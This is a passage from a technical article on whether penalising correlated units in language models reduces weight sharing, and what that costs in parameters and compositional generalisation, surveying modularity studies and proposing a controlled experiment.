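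None of this evidence comes from EMO. Its experts might be harder to interpret than standard ones, because an expert that only closes brackets has a narrower job than one that must help process every word of a medical article. Orthogonality losses don't settle the question either, because they compare whole experts. Two experts can have perpendicular outputs even if every unit in both responds to several unrelated concepts. A direct test would extract circuits for the same tasks from EMO and its standard counterpart, then compare how many units each circuit needs and how many of those units respond to only one concept.

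## What a model loses when it shares less

Sharing makes a model harder to edit, but it saves parameters and may help the model handle combinations of concepts that never appeared in training. Oskin expects decorrelation to reduce both benefits. The July study found no loss of compression at 125 million parameters and did not test new combinations.

### The cost of rebuilding one concept

Suppose twenty units all need to know whether a text is about royalty, in a model whose residual stream is 768 numbers wide. One shared detector needs 768 weights to read the stream, and each of the twenty readers needs one connection to the detector, for a total of 788. If each reader has a private detector, the total is 20 × 768 = 15,360, or about 19.5 times as many. For r readers, the ratio is

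768r / (768 + r)

which stays close to r while r is much smaller than 768. A hub with 1,200 readers, like the largest in Oskin's model without decorrelation, would need 921,600 weights if every reader rebuilt the concept. That is about 0.7% of the whole model for a single concept.

A dense transformer has a fixed number of weights, so sharing less would reduce the number of different things a layer can detect. A layer of 3,072 units has room for 3,072 shared detectors, but only 153 concepts if each concept needs twenty private copies of its detector.

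This count applies only to readers that use the concept for different purposes. If nineteen of the twenty readers are duplicates, the model can drop them and use fewer weights. It is unclear how much of the fall in fan-out in Oskin's sweep came from removing duplicates.

The penalty also discourages the model from simply duplicating a detector within a layer, because twenty identical detectors there would correlate perfectly. The detectors would have to be in different layers or respond to different evidence, perhaps one to "throne" and "crown" and another to "duke" and "prince". Oskin describes the decorrelated model as rebuilding each concept from separate inputs, which fits the rise in fan-in. That rise adds no parameters by itself, since a dense unit has 768 input weights per operand whether it combines two signals or fifteen.

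### When spare capacity hides the cost

A model with enough spare units can stop sharing without predicting any worse. In the first layer of Oskin's original model, each concept had about 180 near-identical units. Replacing them with twenty private detectors would free 160 units. Any harm from sharing less would also be hard to see in a model limited by its training data or training time, because extra parameters would help such a model little. Spare units or limited training could explain why perplexity stayed level across the sweep. Oskin expects sharing less to hurt prediction in models with fewer parameters, but all the models in the sweep were the same size.

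An older experiment suggests that networks with spare capacity may not share many weights between tasks in the first place. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were shuffled. Each task got a new first layer to undo its shuffle, so all the tasks could have used the same later layers. They froze the weights that earlier tasks used, and for each new task the network could either reuse those or use free ones.

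The network reused few weights from earlier tasks while free ones remained, and shared more once a layer was full. The increase was most noticeable in the small output layer. A language model learns all its tasks together, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to test what models that are too small for their data lose when they compress less.

### Two arguments about new combinations

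Oskin's second concern is that a model may rely on shared abstractions to recombine known concepts. Csordás and colleagues give an arithmetic example. Suppose a network learns to compute a × b and (c + d) × e, and a, b, c and d are always between 0 and 9 in training, so c + d can be as large as 18. If both expressions use the same multiplier, training on the second also prepares the network to compute a × b when a is 15, a value that a never takes in training. A separate multiplier for a × b would be trained only on values up to 9.

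Others argue that modular networks generalise better. In *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that has learned to push green boxes and jump over red ones. If its skills are separate from its knowledge of colours, it can also push red boxes and jump over green ones. A network without this separation might have to learn every combination individually.

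*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) tests a version of this argument on functions of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)]

where χ, ψ₁ and ψ₂ each take one number. The modular network processes x₁ and x₂ in separate blocks before combining them. On a bell-shaped function, each block learned the expected quadratic, and the modular design generalised far outside the training range. If each input has 20 possible values, the blocks have to learn 40 values between them, while a lookup table needs 400.

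The two arguments are compatible, because the successful modules here are both separate and reused. The block for x₁ does the same job whatever the value of x₂. A royalty detector kept apart from arithmetic can still be used for both kings and queens. A model with one royalty detector inside a king module and another inside a queen module would also be modular, but nothing it learned about royalty from kings would help with queens. Oskin worries about this second arrangement. Evidence that separate modules help with new combinations therefore doesn't show that a model can safely stop reusing them.

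### Do networks reuse what they learn?

Csordás and colleagues tested separately whether a network specialises its weights and whether it reuses them. They trained a network, froze its weights, and learned an on-off switch for each one, keeping as few weights on as possible while preserving one function. The network has specialised if two functions need different weights, and it has reused weights if it performs the same function twice with the same ones.

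In their test of reuse, a network had to compute the last two digits of a + b and of c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. They tested a feed-forward network and an LSTM, which processes its input in steps. The table gives accuracy on each sum.

| Weights left on | Feed-forward, a + b | Feed-forward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
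| All except those | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

Removing everything the first sum needed barely affected the second, so both networks had learned addition twice. In another test, where addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than in between. Sharing seemed to depend more on where information entered and left the network than on whether the computation was the same.

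The proposed explanation is that moving information is hard for these networks. To reuse an adder, a network must bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same form, but the weights that move the numbers also transform them. This problem should be smaller in a transformer, which applies the same weights at every position and uses attention to move information between positions. That may be one reason ordinary language models reuse components across tasks.

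However, Csordás and colleagues also found that some weights in a transformer served particular combinations of words. They trained the transformer and an LSTM on the full range of commands in SCAN, a task in which a model must translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They then chose which weights to keep using examples where "jump" appeared only by itself, though other verbs appeared in combinations. Accuracy on commands such as "jump twice" fell sharply, although the remaining weights should still have handled them if the models had a general rule for "twice". In the LSTM's output layer, this selection had removed almost half the weights for "JUMP".

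This evidence is weaker than it looks, because selecting a small set of weights can create a shortcut that the complete model doesn't use, as Drori found in weight-sparse models. Later research is more favourable to reuse. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used pruning to look for separate subroutines in vision and language networks. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, cite it as showing that networks without built-in modules can develop modular parts.

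In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) looked more closely at reuse in a transformer. They trained a 58-million-parameter encoder-decoder model on about 83,000 examples of ten string operations and their combinations. The operations included copying a string, reversing it, repeating it, and swapping its first and last symbols. For each operation, they searched for the smallest set of units that reproduced the full model's predictions when every other unit was fixed at its average.

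All six circuits for operations on a single string scored above 0.94 for faithfulness, where 1 means that the circuit's predictions match the full model's. The circuits for swapping, repeating and "echo", which copies a string and then repeats its last symbol, also did well at plain copying. This makes sense because all three operations involve copying. But some of the agreement is automatic, because copying and echoing a ten-symbol string give the same first ten symbols. Mondorf and colleagues therefore also scored the circuits on just the positions where the correct outputs differ.

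In one study, circuits for related operations shared units, and combining circuits could reproduce behaviour outside the scope of the original ones. This is good evidence that the model builds complex operations from reusable parts. It doesn't show that reuse caused the model to generalise, because the training data already included combinations of operations and the study had no comparison model that shared less.

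### Modules must learn to fit together

Schug and colleagues controlled the modules more directly. A teacher network had eight modules, each a set of weights. For each task, it summed at most K of them to form the network that produced the answers. Student networks were given examples from a task but not which modules it used. The researchers held out a quarter of the possible module combinations and checked that every module still appeared in training.

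Two of the four kinds of student were hypernetworks, which generate another network's weights and can represent a task as a sum of modules. The other two, ANIL and MAML, were monolithic. ANIL adjusts only its output layer for each task, while MAML adjusts all its weights.

| Student | K = 1, training tasks | K = 1, held-out tasks | K = 2, training tasks | K = 2, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
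| ANIL | 66% | 56% | 60% | 60% |
| MAML | 65% | 47% | 61% | 61% |
| Linear hypernetwork | 88% | 27% | 90% | 87% |
| Nonlinear hypernetwork | 96% | 27% | 97% | 96% |

With K = 2, the modular students did nearly as well on held-out tasks as on familiar ones. With K = 1, they did worse on held-out tasks than the monolithic students. The modular design therefore helped only when training used the modules together.

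Modules can be individually correct but incompatible, because adding two modules works only if matching units occupy the same position in both. Suppose training pairs module 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. Modules 1, 2 and 3 then become compatible with one another, as do 4, 5 and 6, but module 1 may not fit module 6. Training on tasks that use modules 3 and 4 together as well connects the two groups and lets the student combine any modules.

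Even when the modules fitted, the nonlinear hypernetwork did worse on tasks that combined more of them. After training with at most two modules per task, it scored 78% on held-out tasks with up to four and 33% with up to eight. Too many spare modules could also prevent generalisation, because a student could devote one module to each training task and never learn what the tasks had in common. Spare capacity could thus hide the loss of compression from weak sharing while worsening the loss of generalisation. Schug and colleagues didn't clearly see this problem in their two grid-world environments, so it may depend on the task.

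*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* also warns that building a network from modules doesn't guarantee that each will take on a useful function.

### Generalisation without built-in modules

Ordinary networks can also learn to recombine parts, given enough data and units. Redhardt and colleagues gave standard feed-forward networks an input and a description of a task, which combined up to three of 16 modules at different strengths. Across six ways of describing a task, the best networks explained 95–100% of the variance in the answers to held-out tasks.

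With six possible strengths per module, there are 125,376 such tasks. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can handle all of them with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising every task separately would take capacity that grows exponentially with the number of modules combined in each task. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the compact solution, but larger networks found it more reliably in the experiments. Networks did worse when some modules were rare in training or when groups of modules never appeared together.

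When a network succeeded, a linear decoder could identify the modules a task used from the network's hidden activity. When it failed, deeper layers lost this information even if the input had included it explicitly. Success therefore seems to require a consistent representation of each part, though not necessarily in a single unit. A decorrelated model could spread "royalty" over many weakly correlated units and still represent it the same way for kings and queens. Oskin's fan-out measure might also miss components that read only a little of the "royalty" direction.

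Decorrelation might even help a model generalise. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that vision models which generalise well represent different concepts along nearly perpendicular directions. If this structure is perfectly linear, seeing each concept value in two combinations during training is enough to predict the remaining combinations. This is only indirect support for Oskin's penalty, because perpendicular concepts and uncorrelated units are different properties.

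Making a model larger doesn't solve every problem that requires combining steps. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) studies tasks that chain two steps. When the task used 50 symbols, a model suddenly went from failing on test examples to getting them all right once it had about 20,000 training examples. The amount of data needed depended mainly on the task, not on the model's size or design.

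Writing out intermediate steps may help a transformer reuse its parts. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) considers tasks with T steps and D choices at each step, which makes Dᵀ possible tasks, or 100,000 with ten choices and five steps. The paper proves that learning from a number of tasks roughly proportional to D, apart from logarithmic factors, can be enough to generalise to all of them. In experiments on parity problems, transformers did poorly when answering directly but generalised when they wrote out the steps, probably because written steps let the model apply the same weights to each intermediate result.

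Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, suggest another way for transformers to reuse operations. They show that the weights of several attention heads together act as a short code for the operation to apply between two positions, and link these codes to performance on unseen combinations. If transformers reuse operations this way, much of their ability to recombine concepts may be in attention, and counting feed-forward readers would miss it.

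The more recent *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) similarly distinguishes parts from memorised sequences in reasoning. It gives conditions under which training can recover separate skills and the mechanisms that pass information between them. Unlike a memorised sequence of steps, which is tied to its original context, a recovered skill works wherever its inputs are available. None of this research compares language models with and without a decorrelation penalty.

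### Learning quickly or doing two things at once

Sharing can also speed up learning, but it causes interference when a network performs two tasks at once. Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen developed this account using small networks and simple tasks. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) describes the choice of how much to share as an optimisation problem whose solution depends on the demands of the environment.

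Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, tested it in a deeper network for a simulated drone. The network received a GPS position and a camera image and could report a location or a type of object, which gave four tasks, one for each pairing of input and output. The researchers fixed how many hidden units the tasks shared, from none to all, and trained the remaining weights.

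More sharing made learning faster but increased errors when the network did two tasks at once. For example, it might have to find a location from the GPS position while identifying an object in the image. If all tasks share hidden units, each input can also affect the answer to the other task. Some interference remained even when the tasks shared no hidden units.

In a second experiment, Ravi and colleagues let the network learn how much to share. They varied the proportion of training in which it had to do two tasks at once, from 0% to 90%. Raising this proportion made the representations less similar and slowed learning.

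A language model handles many computations in parallel, but it uses a separate set of activations at each token position. It can therefore apply one royalty detector at twenty positions without mixing up the results. Interference is more likely when one position needs several computations at once. Decorrelation could help in that case, but it might also slow learning. Oskin compares prediction quality only at the end of training, so the comparison wouldn't show whether a decorrelated model had learned more slowly and then caught up.

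### What equal perplexity can't show

Oskin measured prediction on held-out web text and LAMBADA. Both contain new sentences, but neither separates familiar combinations of concepts from unfamiliar ones. Suppose 1% of tokens depend on an unfamiliar combination, and decorrelation raises the loss on those tokens by 0.5 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct token by about 40%. The average loss would rise by only 0.005, taking perplexity from 20 to 20.1, and chance differences between training runs could easily hide a change that small.

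Scores on familiar tasks can also give a misleading ranking. Schug and colleagues' nonlinear hypernetworks scored 96% on familiar tasks and 27% on held-out ones in one condition, and 97% and 96% in the other. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) reports on networks that learned to transform short rows of symbols. Telling these networks which task they were doing improved their scores on familiar transformations but lowered them on ten held-out combinations and on entirely new transformations.

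The two-digit experiment by Cogswell and colleagues is the closest existing test of a decorrelation penalty on new combinations, and the penalty improved accuracy. This is only weak evidence against Oskin's concern, because the experiment tested whether a model can ignore a misleading clue, which is a different skill from using one concept in several contexts.

### A direct test

A better experiment would train language models at four sizes, from perhaps 15 to 125 million parameters, with four penalty strengths including zero. Five successful runs per setting would give 80 models. The researchers would train every model on the same web text, mixed with examples of twenty string operations applied two at a time. There are 400 ordered pairs of operations, counting an operation followed by itself. The researchers would keep 100 of these pairs out of training and make sure that every operation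 still came first in many training pairs and second in many, so that no group of operations was paired only within itself.

Each model would then be tested on new strings, some with familiar pairs of operations and some with held-out pairs. Comparing held-out scores among models that score equally on familiar pairs would separate the ability to combine operations from general skill. A second test could use ordinary language, for instance by removing every training passage that mentions both queens and abdication but keeping those that mention only one.

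The researchers should also check whether the penalty reduced sharing. They could group duplicate readers before counting fan-out, then disable the units that perform one operation and count how many pairs fail. Tracking scores throughout training would show whether the model learns more slowly.

If a model compresses less well when it shares less, the penalty should hurt prediction more in smaller models. If new combinations require shared abstractions, stronger penalties should lower scores on held-out pairs, even when scores on familiar pairs are equal. If new combinations depend on separation instead, those held-out scores should rise. If the penalty mostly removes duplicates, held-out scores should hardly change, and the smallest models might predict better because they would have more free units.
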